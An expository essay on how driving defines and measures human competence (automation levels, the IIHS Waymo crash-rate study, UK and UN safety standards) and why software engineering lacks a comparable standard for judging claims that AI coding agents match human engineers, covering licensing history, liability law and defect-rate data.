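# The Missing Competence Standard for Software Work and What It Means for AI Agents

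## How driving defines and measures a competent human

A competence standard is an agreed statement of what adequate performance is, with ways to test for it and to measure results in practice. Driving has a flawed standard, while open-ended software work has none. Employers have managed without one for decades, but its absence matters more now that companies sell coding agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out software tasks over many steps, using tools such as a terminal and a code repository. Some sellers present their agents as equal to a human engineer, or as safe to run unsupervised, meaning nobody checks each result before it takes effect.

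If a company claims that its car drives as safely as a person, a regulator can check the car against traffic law, give it a version of the driving test, and compare its crashes per mile with those of human drivers on the same streets. Each of these checks has problems, some of them serious, but everyone involved knows roughly what they are arguing about. When a company claims that its agent is as good as a software engineer, a buyer has no agreed way to check whether that is true. No body of law sets out how to write a correct program, working programmers haven't all passed a common test, and there is no accepted figure for how often a competent programmer makes mistakes.

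### The automation levels and their imitators

Much of the vocabulary of automated driving comes from J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International that sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (none) to 5 (complete). *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to J3016, explains the levels by the user's role and counts anyone who still has to pay attention as driving, however much the car helps. At Level 2, the car steers, brakes and accelerates while a person supervises. At Level 3, the system drives but a person must be available to take over on request, according to *Levels of Automation* from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). A Level 4 system needs no human driver within a limited service area, and a Level 5 system would need none anywhere. Level 5 vehicles do not yet exist, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less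 often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation.

Writers on coding agents have copied the driving levels. *The Five Levels* (Willison, 2026) summarises Dan Shapiro's version. After watching dozens of companies adopt AI for writing code, Shapiro recognised the pattern and wrote that "the federal government had been there first – but for cars" (quoted in another commentary titled *The Five Levels*). His level 0 is autocomplete. Level 1 is a "coding intern" that writes boilerplate under full review, and level 2 is a "junior developer" whose human partner still reviews every line. At level 3 the AI writes most of the code and the person reviews it full-time. At level 4 the person works on specifications and plans, like a manager. Level 5 is the "dark software factory", which turns specifications into software without needing people.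 The software company Tessl published a similar scale for agents, also modelled on the driving levels.

An SAE level specifies who does the driving but not how well. A robotaxi that crashed often would still be a Level 4 vehicle as long as it needed no human driver, so regulators have to judge its quality by other means, which the coding scales lack. Shapiro's rungs are also named after job titles, which implies a comparison with people that nobody has made. A tool is at the "junior developer" rung if its user reads every line, so the rung describes what the user does. A Level 4 vehicle also has stated limits on place and weather, while the summary of Shapiro's scale gives no such limits for any rung.

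### Rules, a test and a crash rate

The competence standard for driving has three parts. Traffic law, together with the Highway Code in Britain, defines correct driving, including who gives way, how fast one may go and what signs mean. In the licensing test, an examiner watches a new driver handle ordinary traffic and marks the drive against a fixed framework. The state bars anyone who has not passed from driving alone, whereas most programmers need no licence. Crash rates measure how drivers perform over years when no examiner is watching.

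Anyone comparing a machine with people must make some of the same choices that go into a crash rate. The reference human is the person or group used for comparison, such as an average, licensed, careful or expert worker. The human baseline is that reference human's measured performance on the same tasks under stated conditions, such as crashes per million miles on particular roads in particular years. Exposure is the amount of activity over which one counts errors, usually miles for driving. A machine is "human-equivalent" if it performs at least as well as a reference human on a set of tasks, so a claim of equivalence is undefined unless it names both the reference human and the tasks.

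A driving test can assess drivers before they have a record, but it samples only a short stretch of driving. Crash rates cover all driving, including by people who are drunk or tired, but take longer to collect. A regulator deciding whether to allow a new system onto the road has plenty of test results but little crash data.

### Sixty-four crashes in fifty million miles

The most recent worked example is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger), a July 2026 preprint from IIHS. The study covers the four urban areas where the robotaxi company Waymo ran cars with no human driver between 2021 and 2024. Its human benchmark is everyone who drove in those areas in the same years. It excludes interstates and freeways, where driverless Waymo cars did not yet operate.

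In the human baseline, drivers had 901,525 police-reported crash involvements over about 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million miles. A collision between two human drivers counts as two involvements. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 comparable involvements in 49.957 million miles, or 1.28 per million, which is 68% lower. The estimate is uncertain because it rests on only 64 involvements, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 60% lower to 75% lower.

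| Urban area | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The Austin row (4% higher in IIHS's own summary because of rounding) is based on only two Waymo crashes. With one fewer, Waymo's crash rate would have been 48% lower than that of local human drivers. Human drivers in Phoenix have almost twice the crash rate of those in San Francisco. Part of that gap may be due to reporting rules, since Arizona's threshold for a police-reported crash was $300 of damage, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas. A robotaxi with three crashes per million miles would have a lower crash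 rate than human drivers in Phoenix but a higher one than those in San Francisco.

Waymo also spread its miles across the four areas differently from human drivers, but this barely distorted the total. If people had driven Waymo's mileage in each area and crashed at the local human rate, they would have had about 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, or 67% fewer.

Arriving at the number 64 was hard because companies had to report far more than human drivers do. Until June 2025, NHTSA's order required them to report almost any physical contact, even a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. By contrast, IIHS notes that about half of all human crashes, and about a third of those that cause injury, are never reported to the police. To make the two comparable, Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 company records, merged duplicates to get 977 incidents, and dropped those that happened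 off public roads, under manual driving, or without an actual crash. That left 736 across all companies. They then read every narrative and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known company name on it. Including "maybe" cases, 159 incidents qualified, and 64 of these involved Waymo cars in driverless operation.

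Waymo's measured crash rate depends heavily on that judgement. Its driverless cars accounted for 372 of the 736 incidents, of which the researchers rated 25 as police-reportable and 39 as maybe. Counting all 372 gives Waymo a rate of 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate of 4.06. Counting only the 25 gives a rate of 0.5, which is 88% below the human rate. Using the 7.4 would be unfair because it includes every scrape, while the human rate includes only police-reported crashes, but a reader who saw only the raw totals would not know that. The researchers could partly check their ratings against company reports, which mentioned police involvement in 68% of the cases they rated reportable and 16% of those they rated not reportable. They also kept the "maybe" cases in the count, which works against Waymo.

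Being involved in a crash also doesn't mean the driver made a mistake. The Waymo car was standing still in 28 of the 64 cases, and the researchers thought it was, or might have been, the main contributor in only 10. The human baseline also includes both drivers who caused a crash and drivers who just happened to be in one.

Teoh and colleagues acknowledge further limits. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so they could not calculate a crash rate from the 41 comparable crashes of its former rival Cruise. Waymo's San Francisco service covered roughly the city, while the human figures include Oakland and other surrounding areas. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, against 8% of the human ones, and nobody has the mileage by speed limit needed to correct for this. About half of the crashed Waymo cars were empty, which favors Waymo in the comparison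 of injury crashes (81% lower), since an empty car has no occupants to hurt. There were no deaths, but at the human rate one would expect only about one fatal involvement in 50 million miles, so this is weak evidence, and any conclusion about fatalities would require far more driving.

The 68% figure is still believable for Waymo in those places and years. The researchers cite earlier studies that used other methods and found reductions of 64% and 55%. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) cites an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for the overall driving population. Waymo supplied the data for that analysis, so it is less independent than it looks, but the results are all in the same direction.

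The 68% figure does not show whether the cars are safe, as Teoh and colleagues point out. Their baseline includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers, so it describes how people drive on average. A person at their best may drive much better.

### Which human?

British lawmakers have had to choose between these two human drivers, and the record of that choice is the best available evidence that driving's standard is still unsettled. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, spent four years reviewing automated vehicles. According to the Department for Transport, they put forward three options: an automated vehicle could be as safe as a competent and careful human driver, as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident, or safer overall than the average human driver. All respondents wanted the vehicles to be safer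 than human drivers in general, but they otherwise disagreed. The Commissions' January 2022 report left the choice to the government.

The candidate standards differ in what they measure as well as in how strict they are. "Safer than average" is a claim about rates that a study like the IIHS one can test, but a fleet could meet it even if individual cars did things no sober driver would do. "Does not cause a fault accident" needs a specified time period, because nearly every driver would meet it over a single week. "Competent and careful" describes conduct and does not specify a crash rate.

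Parliament based its standard on how a driver behaves and added a measure of overall road safety. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles aimed at ensuring that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that roads in Great Britain become safer than they would otherwise be. On 17 June 2026 the Department for Transport published a draft for public comment, which sets the bar at the level of such drivers rather than above it. The department reasons that a careful and competent driver is already safer than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or careless.

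The department asked for a definition of a careful and competent driver in a 2025 call for evidence. It received 80 responses and concedes that no clear definition emerged. Respondents instead listed behaviours: smooth control, spotting hazards early, obeying the law, reading other road users and adjusting to the weather. They gave largely the same list when asked to describe a driver who was better than careful and competent. Members of the public in six workshops also talked about behaviour rather than statistics, and often found the phrase ambiguous. One participant suggested the advanced driving exam as a benchmark, and the idea was well received.

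Others objected to using a human standard at all. The Department for Transport's separate summary of the responses says many criticised comparison with human drivers, particularly the "average" one, because it risks entrenching an unambitious or poorly defined standard. Several respondents pointed to rail and aviation, where the public expects much more. Some proposed judging before deployment whether the developer had followed good design and testing practice, and comparing the system with people only once in-service data existed. This is a serious alternative because it avoids having to define the human standard when there is least evidence, but it also gives up the one standard that ordinary people understand.

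The draft contains ten principles, all of them in terms of behaviour. Vehicles should:

- follow traffic law and the Highway Code
- keep control at all times
- anticipate and respond to hazards
- adapt to road and weather conditions
- behave predictably
- improve road safety for all
- interact safely with other road users, especially those most at risk
- interact safely with emergency services
- drive themselves only within their design limits
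- suit the territory where they operate

None of the ten includes a number, but the last includes a condition that human data used for comparison should come from comparable places and represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. The IIHS baseline of 4.06 would meet none of these requirements.

Respondents had suggested a numerical standard, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but the Department for Transport declined to include one. British deployments are too small to yield statistically significant results in the short to medium term, crash risk differs between types of road, and problems at some police forces have made local collision figures unreliable. A collision rate would also be available too late for the official who decides on authorisation. The draft therefore bases authorisation on how a vehicle behaves and covers outcomes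 afterwards, in a yearly report on the fleet.

The existing system for testing human drivers is useful for marking the behaviour of automated vehicles. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, which runs Britain's driving tests, has worked with the Vehicle Certification Agency on a set of "behavioural competencies" for these vehicles, adapting the framework that examiners use on people. It was first applied to assessing commercial pilot schemes. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering another route for automated lane keeping systems. It would define a competent and careful driver as one with the proficiency of an existing driver who qualifies for admission to the examiner training programme of the CBR, the Dutch driving-test organisation. This is a clever alternative to the British approach of breaking competence down into behaviours, because researchers can find drivers who qualify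 and measure how they drive.

International rules now also use the word "competent". On 24 June 2026, a United Nations vehicle standards forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes common safety requirements and a shared method for validating vehicles. The system must perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, and manufacturers must run audited safety management systems and monitor performance after deployment. Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States support the rules, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

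Sources disagree on when the rules take effect. WAM, the Emirati state news agency, expected them to enter into force within about a month of adoption. The Straits Times gives January 2027, which fits the British department's expectation of early 2027. The dates may differ because the forum's work comprises two instruments, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Countries can also stay out, because the draft regulation does not enter into force for parties that notify their disagreement (United Nations, 2026).

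The adopted text also does not settle who the competent and careful driver is. In May 2026 the United Kingdom proposed guidance under which each manufacturer would explain how it determines and applies the concept, which it could do through either a reference driver or behaviours, according to the GlobalAutoRegs database entry *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). The entry shows that delegates were still working through revised versions that September. If the British wording survives, two manufacturers could meet the same requirement with quite different ideas of a competent and careful driver.

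### What software would need

A century of law, compulsory tests and police records makes it possible to support a claim like "68% fewer crashes than people in these four cities", but these sources still don't define exactly who counts as a competent human driver. To support even a comparison like that for software, someone would have to supply four things.

One is a task definition. The Waymo result covers surface streets in named areas. A claim about an agent would need a similar boundary, such as fixing reported faults in an existing web application, and a statement of what counts as finished. Defining the task is hard because software requests are often incomplete or mistaken, and noticing that is part of the job.

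Software work would also need a test that competent engineers pass and incompetent ones fail, and that an assessor can apply to both agents and people, as the British agencies are trying to do with the examiners' framework.

The comparison also needs a measure of exposure, and software has no obvious equivalent of the mile. Lines written, changes released and hours worked are all possible units, but choosing a different one can reverse the result. If an agent writes twice as many lines as a person to do the same thing, with the same number of faults, it has half the faults per line but is no better. Whatever the unit, both sides' work would have to be inspected equally closely for faults. If one team logs every glitch in an agent's code while another records only the human mistakes that customers complain about, the comparison has the same flaw as the one between 7.4 and 4.06.

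The last requirement is to specify a reference population, including which engineers it covers, how much experience they have, and whether they work alone or with colleagues who check their code. The Dutch definition works because the CBR already decides whom it will train as an examiner. The software industry would need to agree on a group with a comparable entry requirement, then measure how often its members make mistakes.

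## Why software engineers were never generally licensed

Professional Engineers (PEs) were a candidate for such a group in the United States. States give the title to engineers who meet their entry requirements. A PE holds a licence, which is permission from the state that a person must have by law to practise an activity, whereas a certification is voluntary. From 1998, Texas officials and some software engineers tried to extend the PE licence to software. They got as far as a national exam, which closed in 2019 because too few people took it. Some of the obstacles were peculiar to American engineering law. Others would hinder any attempt to define a competent programmer, and therefore any claim that a coding agent is as good as one.

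### From Texas to a national exam

Texas created its engineering board in 1937, after an explosion at the New London School killed nearly 300 students and teachers, according to the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors. The state also controls the title "engineer", and the Texas Legislature's *Texas Engineering Practice Act* defines an engineer as a person licensed to practise engineering there. In 1998 Texas opened that licence to software engineers, and the board asked two professional societies to help it work out what an exam should test.

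The societies were the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the Computer Society of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). They had worked together since 1993 to make software engineering a profession, through projects on a body of knowledge, a curriculum and a code of ethics, but the Texas request divided them.

An ACM advisory panel asked the Texas officials why they wanted to license software engineers. They replied, "To assure the public safety," according to *Not Now, Not Like This*, an article in ACM's magazine explaining its position. The panel agreed that no licence could do this, because nobody knew how to write a test that would identify people whose programs never endanger anyone. Some members thought that states would license software engineers anyway and that ACM should help them do it well, but the majority feared that helping would look like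 endorsement. In May 1999 ACM's governing council opposed licensing, calling it premature and no remedy for unreliable software. A year later the council decided that the societies' joint committee had become too closely tied to licensing and withdrew from it, according to ACM (2002).

IEEE carried on, backing a national exam together with the Texas board and the National Society of Professional Engineers. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) first gave the exam in April 2013. Twelve people took it and six passed.

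Demand for the exam never grew much. By early 2018, NCEES had held it five times for a total of 81 candidates, and only 19 people had registered for the next sitting. NCEES rules call for a review when an exam attracts fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings. In February 2018, the NCEES board voted to stop offering the exam after April 2019. The final total was probably somewhat higher than 81, since two more sittings followed that count. However, the Florida engineering board, FBPE, describes the 81 as people who had "requested seating", so some may not have turned up.

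### Mandatory in forty states

In 2014, a year after the licensing exam was first given, supporters could say that 40 states required certain software engineers to be licensed. The exam drew about 16 candidates a year. Both figures can be right because "certain" excluded nearly all software engineers.

States required a licence from engineers who offered their services directly to the public and worked on systems whose failure could harm public health, safety or welfare. A consultant who designed control software for a town's water supply might have needed one, while an employee writing software for a pacemaker company usually would not. Nearly all states exempt engineers who work in industry or for the federal government, according to *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (Knight and Leveson, 2002), which presents the findings of an ACM task force that Knight and Leveson chaired. In Texas,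 a 2003 bill explicitly listed computer software among the manufactured products that the exemption covers, but it let the licensing board require a licensed engineer's seal on particular products if public safety called for it.

Supporters of licensing openly expected only a very small percentage of software professionals to need a licence, and remarked that some of the people who objected most were probably exempt. They argued that the exemptions were narrower than critics supposed, since a group convened by NCEES had found that only 11 jurisdictions named public utilities in their exemptions and only one exempted state and local government agencies. But the exemption for people who make a company's products matters far more for software, because most programmers do that for a living.

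Another possible explanation for the low turnout is that most states license people simply as a "Professional Engineer", without naming a branch of engineering. Someone who qualified through the electrical exam could take on software work without taking another exam, if they judged themselves competent to do it. The number of candidates is therefore a poor measure of how many licensed engineers were writing software.

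Licences are also uncommon in some other branches of engineering. Knight and Leveson's task force found in 2001 that about 40% of civil engineers held a PE licence, but only about 10% of electrical engineers did. Civil engineers need one because public authorities require a licensed engineer's approval before accepting designs for buildings and roads. Few software buyers had to ask for similar approval.

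### Objections to the American exam

Many of Knight and Leveson's objections concern the PE system and would not apply if legislators designed a different one. PE candidates must take an eight-hour exam on the fundamentals of engineering, which in 2001 included chemistry, fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. The afternoon paper covers the candidate's own discipline, but software could not have its own paper because NCEES first required at least 100 accredited university departments in the subject. Knight and Leveson knew of no accredited undergraduate programme in software engineering in the country, though there were 21 by 2014.

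Supporters replied that the unfamiliar topics made up a small part of the exam, that candidates could learn them in a review course, and that fluid mechanics is useful to someone writing software for a water treatment plant. The last point is a reasonable argument for testing that engineer on fluid mechanics, but not for testing someone who writes software for a bank.

The exam's multiple-choice format was also a problem. NCEES had adopted it after candidates brought legal challenges over subjective marking, and Knight and Leveson doubted that it could test skill with safety-critical software. Their doubt seems justified, because much of the skill lies in noticing what a specification leaves out, and a list of four answers gives the candidate a large hint. But the objection applies only to multiple-choice exams. Driving examiners use their judgement within a fixed marking framework, and graduates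 of accredited software engineering programmes in Canada could qualify through supervised experience and exams on law and ethics.

Knight and Leveson also complained that engineers would have to register, and usually pay $80 to $200 a year, in every state where their employer had a branch or sold its product. Many competent programmers had no computer science degree, although some states later let experience make up for missing qualifications. The licence did not name a discipline, so holders had to decide for themselves whether they were qualified to work on software. A state board could punish engineers for taking on work they were not qualified to do, but only after they had done it.

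The industry exemption was the most damaging of these flaws. Companies and government bodies produce almost all safety-critical software, so a licence that applied only to consultants and teachers would have missed nearly everyone whose mistakes could kill people. This argument defeats the Texas scheme as it stood but not licensing in general, because a legislature could require a licensed engineer to approve certain software, as it already does for bridges.

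### Objections that concern software itself

Other objections would apply under any licensing law. Knight and Leveson's most important one is that software engineering had no comprehensive, agreed body of knowledge for safety-critical systems. An IEEE committee was trying to write down what every software engineer should know but had explicitly left out the knowledge that such systems need. Researchers had also done little to test which software engineering techniques work, so an exam committee would have had no good basis for deciding what to include.

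Canadian advocates of licensing answered that most software failures come from ignoring simple, well-accepted design principles, and that many programmers had never heard of them. If so, an exam on those principles alone would be worth having, even without a complete body of knowledge. But the advocates admitted that nobody had settled what the core of that knowledge should be, and Ontario began licensing before anyone had. By 2002 it had licensed about 300 engineers who specialised in software. Most had trained in other branches of engineering, and many lacked the computer science that the advocates considered essential.

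Canada also shows that protecting a title is much easier than defining competence. Its engineering regulators control who may use the word "engineer". When Memorial University of Newfoundland started a software engineering programme outside its engineering faculty, two engineering bodies sued over the name, and the parties eventually agreed to let a mediation panel decide. Alberta later exempted people who work in software from its restriction on the title, but neither the title rules nor the dispute over them established how well anyone could program.

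Knight and Leveson also argued that software changes too fast for exams that take about three years to update. Most states issued licences for life, so someone who graduated in 1970 could still be legally qualified without having learned anything since. Supporters of licensing said in 2014 that most states required continuing education. The strength of the objection to exams depends on what they cover, because programming tools go out of date much faster than the principle that a safety system shouldn't rely on a single sensor.

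Licensing exams are meant to establish minimal competence. Employers wanted more programmers than they could find, so no state was likely to set a pass mark that excluded many of them, and Knight and Leveson concluded that a minimal exam would do little for the quality of safety-critical software. Advocates compared the licence to a doctor's, which doesn't guarantee patients the best doctor but makes it very unlikely that they get an unqualified one. Whether a similar minimum standard would help in software depends on how much harm comes from people who don't meet it, and neither side offered figures for that.

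It is also unclear who should need the licence. Knight and Leveson list requirements writers, designers, coders, testers and project managers, and ask whether someone who uses a spreadsheet is practising software engineering. Other branches of engineering partly solve this problem by requiring a licence only for the person who approves the design. But a structural engineer can check a building against a building code before approving it. *Not Now, Not Like This* points out that "We do not have building codes for programs," so a licensed software engineer would have had no agreed standard to check a program against before signing it.

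ACM's council went further and argued that the public would take a licence as a guarantee that its holder could produce consistently reliable software. This is a higher standard than other professions apply to their licences. A driving licence doesn't guarantee that its holder will never crash, and people seem to understand that. The council was right, however, that Texas officials had justified their licence as a public safety measure when nobody had evidence that it would make the public safer.

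### Negligence and malpractice

Courts could in principle have supplied a standard without licensing, because they decide whether someone was negligent by comparing their conduct with a standard of care. *Software as a Profession* (Choi, 2020) distinguishes the two main versions of that standard in American law. In an ordinary negligence case, the jury asks whether the defendant took reasonable care. It may consider what others in the industry usually do, but it can decide that the whole industry is careless. In a malpractice case against a professional such as a doctor, the jury asks whether the defendant departed from the profession's customary practice, so a doctor who followed that practice has a very strong defence.

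Choi describes a case where the difference could matter. In 2020 the Iowa Democratic Party used an app to report its caucus results. On caucus night, the app crashed, locked people out and misreported votes. A small, fairly inexperienced team had built it in under two months, without independent testing. Its developers said their effort was proportionate because the app was basically a calculator. Under ordinary negligence, a jury could decide that any vote-counting app needs independent testing. Lawyers in a malpractice case would instead need expert witnesses to establish what competent developers customarily do on a small project with that budget and deadline.

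American courts have consistently refused to apply the malpractice standard to software developers. In 1992 a federal court in New Jersey found that computer consultants were not professionals under New York law because they were not bound by state licensing, a higher code of ethics or a higher standard of care. A Wisconsin appeals court reached the same conclusion in 2009 after considering eight characteristics of a profession. In 2013 a court in Florida held that an occupation is not a profession if people can enter it without a degree or a state licence. The exceptions Choi identifies are few and weak. In 1989 a federal appeals court let stand a verdict based on a professional standard, but only because it treated the use of that standard as harmless error.

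The courts' reasoning makes licensing and malpractice liability depend on each other, as Knight and Leveson recognised. If states had licensed software engineers, the engineers would probably have been exposed to malpractice suits and to insurance premiums, which reached $50,000 a year in some professions. Knight and Leveson worried that insurers and juries would then decide what counts as good engineering. That risk was real, but insurers and juries would at least have set a standard.

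Without malpractice, injured customers can still sue for ordinary negligence in theory, but they rarely get far. Software companies sell their products "as is" and disclaim liability in long contracts, as Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* points out, and lawyers have struggled to define the standard of care for developers. Most software failures also cost people money without physically hurting anyone, and American law imposes no general duty to avoid causing purely economic loss by accident. Each branch of law that might apply raises the same question, which the lawyer Jim Dempsey phrased as "How buggy is too buggy?" after surveying warranty, negligence, product liability and certification in a paper outlined in Schneier's *On Software Liabilities*. A court can't answer that question by comparing a program with a competent engineer's work until someone has measured how buggy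 that work is.

### Choi's case for a professional standard

Choi thinks courts should ask why the law defers to some occupations. Courts now look for the outward signs of a profession, such as degrees, licences and codes of ethics. He proposes three conditions for deference. Bad outcomes must be common in the work, they must come from real uncertainty in the field's knowledge, and society must need the work done even when bad outcomes are likely. Medicine meets all three, since patients die even when doctors do everything right and nobody wants doctors to stop practising. Choi argues that software does too, because experts agree that developers can't avoid writing some bad code and almost everything now depends on software.

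He also expects that the profession would gradually produce the agreed account of good practice it lacks. If developers could defend themselves in a lawsuit by showing that they did what competent developers do, they would have a reason to establish what that is.

This is the most promising route to a standard of conduct proposed in the debate, but it could also protect bad habits. If most small teams skip independent testing, skipping it becomes evidence of adequate care. Choi himself cites a criticism that courts in medical cases do not ordinarily survey what doctors actually do, and often accept an expert's bare statement that something is the standard. A software standard could rest on equally thin evidence.

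In a later article, *AI Malpractice*, Choi (2024) reaches a different conclusion about AI modellers, the people who build AI systems. Their work also involves judgement, for example in choosing training data, and even competent modellers produce systems that cause harm. But he judged that AI had not yet become essential to society, as software had. He also expected deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, to make expert opinion more uniform than it is in conventional software. Choi therefore favours strict liability for now, which means that developers pay for the harm their systems cause even if they were careful. As AI becomes part of ordinary life, he would have courts apply the malpractice standard where experts still disagree and ordinary negligence where they come to agree. His view that AI is inessential dates from 2024 and is the part of his argument most likely to be out of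 date.

Rebecca Crootof, reviewing the article in Jotwell, supports strict liability in the near term but questions the test. Each of the three conditions depends on a vague word, such as "substantial", "serious" or "essential", and a judge's early interpretation of it could bind later courts. She also shows how much a company could gain from the malpractice standard. If someone sued OpenAI over harm done with ChatGPT, a jury using ordinary negligence could find the company's precautions inadequate. Under a professional standard, OpenAI could argue that it takes more precautions than most similar companies, and the court would have few established norms for responsible release to judge it by.

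### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Recent proposals disagree about whether the law should judge the engineer, the company or the agent. Musser (2025), in *Software Torts and Software Contracts*, accepts the idea of malpractice for developers but would limit who can sue. He compares two incidents that each caused about $10 billion in losses. In 2017, Russian-backed hackers hid malicious code in accounting software from a Ukrainian company, Linkos Group, which almost certainly couldn't have prevented it. In 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that appears to have been rushed and untested. Most reform proposals cover only flaws that hackers exploit, so they would expose Linkos to liability but not CrowdStrike. Musser would cover all kinds of flaws but allow claims only from people with a contract, or something close to one, with the developer. This would prevent one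 mistake from ruining a company, but it would leave bystanders without a claim.

Sharma, in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), wants to license AI engineers. Her scheme includes accredited degrees, mandatory licences for commercial AI engineering, independent bodies that update codes of practice, and penalties up to loss of the licence, according to a summary by Fordham Law News. Courts would judge individual engineering decisions by a malpractice standard. Choi had doubted that such a standard suits AI engineers, because their field is young and has no consensus. Sharma replies that these are reasons to create a profession, because its institutions would force engineers to work out a consensus.

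Her plan avoids the worst flaw of the Texas scheme because anyone building a commercial AI product would need a licence, so companies could not avoid the requirement by employing their engineers directly. She also hopes that engineers who risk losing their licence would refuse to release unsafe products. But the plan relies on experts agreeing on technical standards after the licences exist, and Ontario's experience gives some reason to doubt that they would. It also covers the people who build AI systems but doesn't settle who is responsible for the code that a coding agent writes for a customer.

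*Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) takes up that problem for licensed work in general. Existing licensing rules don't define what a professional's signature means if an AI system produced the substance of the work. The paper suggests narrower credentials for particular ways of working with AI, or credentials whose holders accept strict liability for any AI output they sign. Strict liability would work even without a definition of competence, because the signer would pay for any errors. But signers and their insurers would want to know how often the agent makes mistakes.

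Others would keep a standard of care and apply it to AI developers. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes holding them to the standard of a prudent expert in their field, using design choices such as safeguards and human oversight as evidence. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* would instead develop ordinary negligence law and extend it to some economic and emotional injuries that arise when an AI model behaves much like a human wrongdoer.

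The "Reasonable Agent Standard" in *Acting with AI* (2026) tests whether the developer built in specific controls that keep people involved in planning. Despite its name, it does not compare the agent with a reasonable person. The paper's example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which may need a user's approval before it edits files or runs commands. An advantage of the standard is that a court could check for such features without understanding machine learning. But these features reveal little about the agent's competence, because an agent that asks permission before every change can still propose bad changes. The standard is least useful to a buyer who wants to stop approving each change.

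### What a licence would have supplied

If the PE licence had caught on in software, researchers would have had a defined group of people to study. Each member would have met a known minimum of education, supervised experience and exam performance, and state boards could have removed those who fell below it. This would have made it easier to choose a reference human, which is one of the things missing from claims that an agent is human-equivalent.

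Licensing software engineers would not have produced an error rate, because state boards had no plans to count the faults in licensed engineers' programs. In driving, the crash rate comes from a separate system from the driving test, and it exists only because police record crashes and governments estimate mileage.

Giving the old exam to an agent wouldn't fill the gap either. An exam samples what candidates know, and examiners assume that a person who does well can handle related work that the exam leaves out. That assumption is less safe for AI. Sharma cites research in which AI systems excelled at standardised tests for medical students, including open-ended questions on clinical reasoning, but failed to write accurate and useful notes from patients' records. If an agent passed the software exam, its buyer would know that it could answer questions set for a minimally competent engineer,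 but would still have to find out how often its code fails.

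## What defect records say about human programmers

Programmers and their employers have counted programming mistakes for decades, though no licensing board did. Their records are the closest thing software has to police crash reports, so they are an obvious source for a human baseline. They provide a well-documented figure for the mistakes people make in training exercises, but much weaker figures for the mistakes left in software that people use.

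### From a mistake to a number

A defect enters the records when somebody notices a fault in a program and logs it. A good log entry gives the type of fault, the stage of work that introduced it, the stage that uncovered it and the time it took to fix. An injected defect is a fault that someone introduces while writing software, whether or not anyone later catches it. An escaped defect passes every check and reaches users. Defect density is the number of defects found per unit of code, usually a thousand lines.

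A simple formula links the first two:

escaped = injected × (1 − d1) × (1 − d2) × …

Each d is the share of the remaining defects that one check catches. As an invented example, suppose a team injects 50 defects per thousand lines. An automated check catches 50% of them, leaving 25. A colleague's review then catches 60% of those, leaving 10, and testing catches 80% of those, leaving 2.

A second team might inject only 10 defects per thousand lines and have a single check that catches 80% of them, so it also releases 2. Customers would see no difference between the teams, although the first team's programmers make five times as many mistakes. If those programmers moved to the second team and kept their habits, its escaped rate would rise from 2 to 10. The escaped rate therefore depends on both the programmers and the checks, and nobody can use it to work out how many defects the programmers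 inject without knowing what share the checks catch.

A review that follows a good automated check may catch a smaller share of the remaining defects, because the check has already removed the easy ones. The formula also requires the total number of defects injected, which is never fully known because some may not have been found. A team can count only the defects it has found, so a team that looks harder appears to have made more mistakes.

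### Humphrey's classroom

The best data on injected defects come from the Personal Software Process (PSP), a method in which programmers record their own time, output and mistakes. The most quoted result appears in SEI (2009), a collection of columns by the method's creator, Watts Humphrey of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. In more than 8,000 programs, 810 industrial developers injected an average of 120 defects per thousand lines, or about one every eight lines. The best 10% injected 29 per thousand lines and the best 1% injected 11. *Are You a Superprogrammer?* (2015), an article for engineers about the same data, reports 61.8 for the best quarter.

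An agent that injected 60 defects per thousand lines on the same exercises would have half the defect rate of the average developer and more than five times that of the top 1%. Whether it was "human-equivalent" would depend on which of these it was compared with.

*Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Engineering* (Shrikanth, Nichols and colleagues, 2021) describes how the course produced such figures. It analyses the records of 1,356 developers who took the course between 1995 and 2006, mostly in industry classes. Each developer wrote the same ten programs in one of five languages. The programs were mainly statistical, were usually 100 or 200 lines long, and took about an afternoon each. The specifications included the formulas, the required test cases and worked examples, so developers didn't have to find out what the customer wanted.

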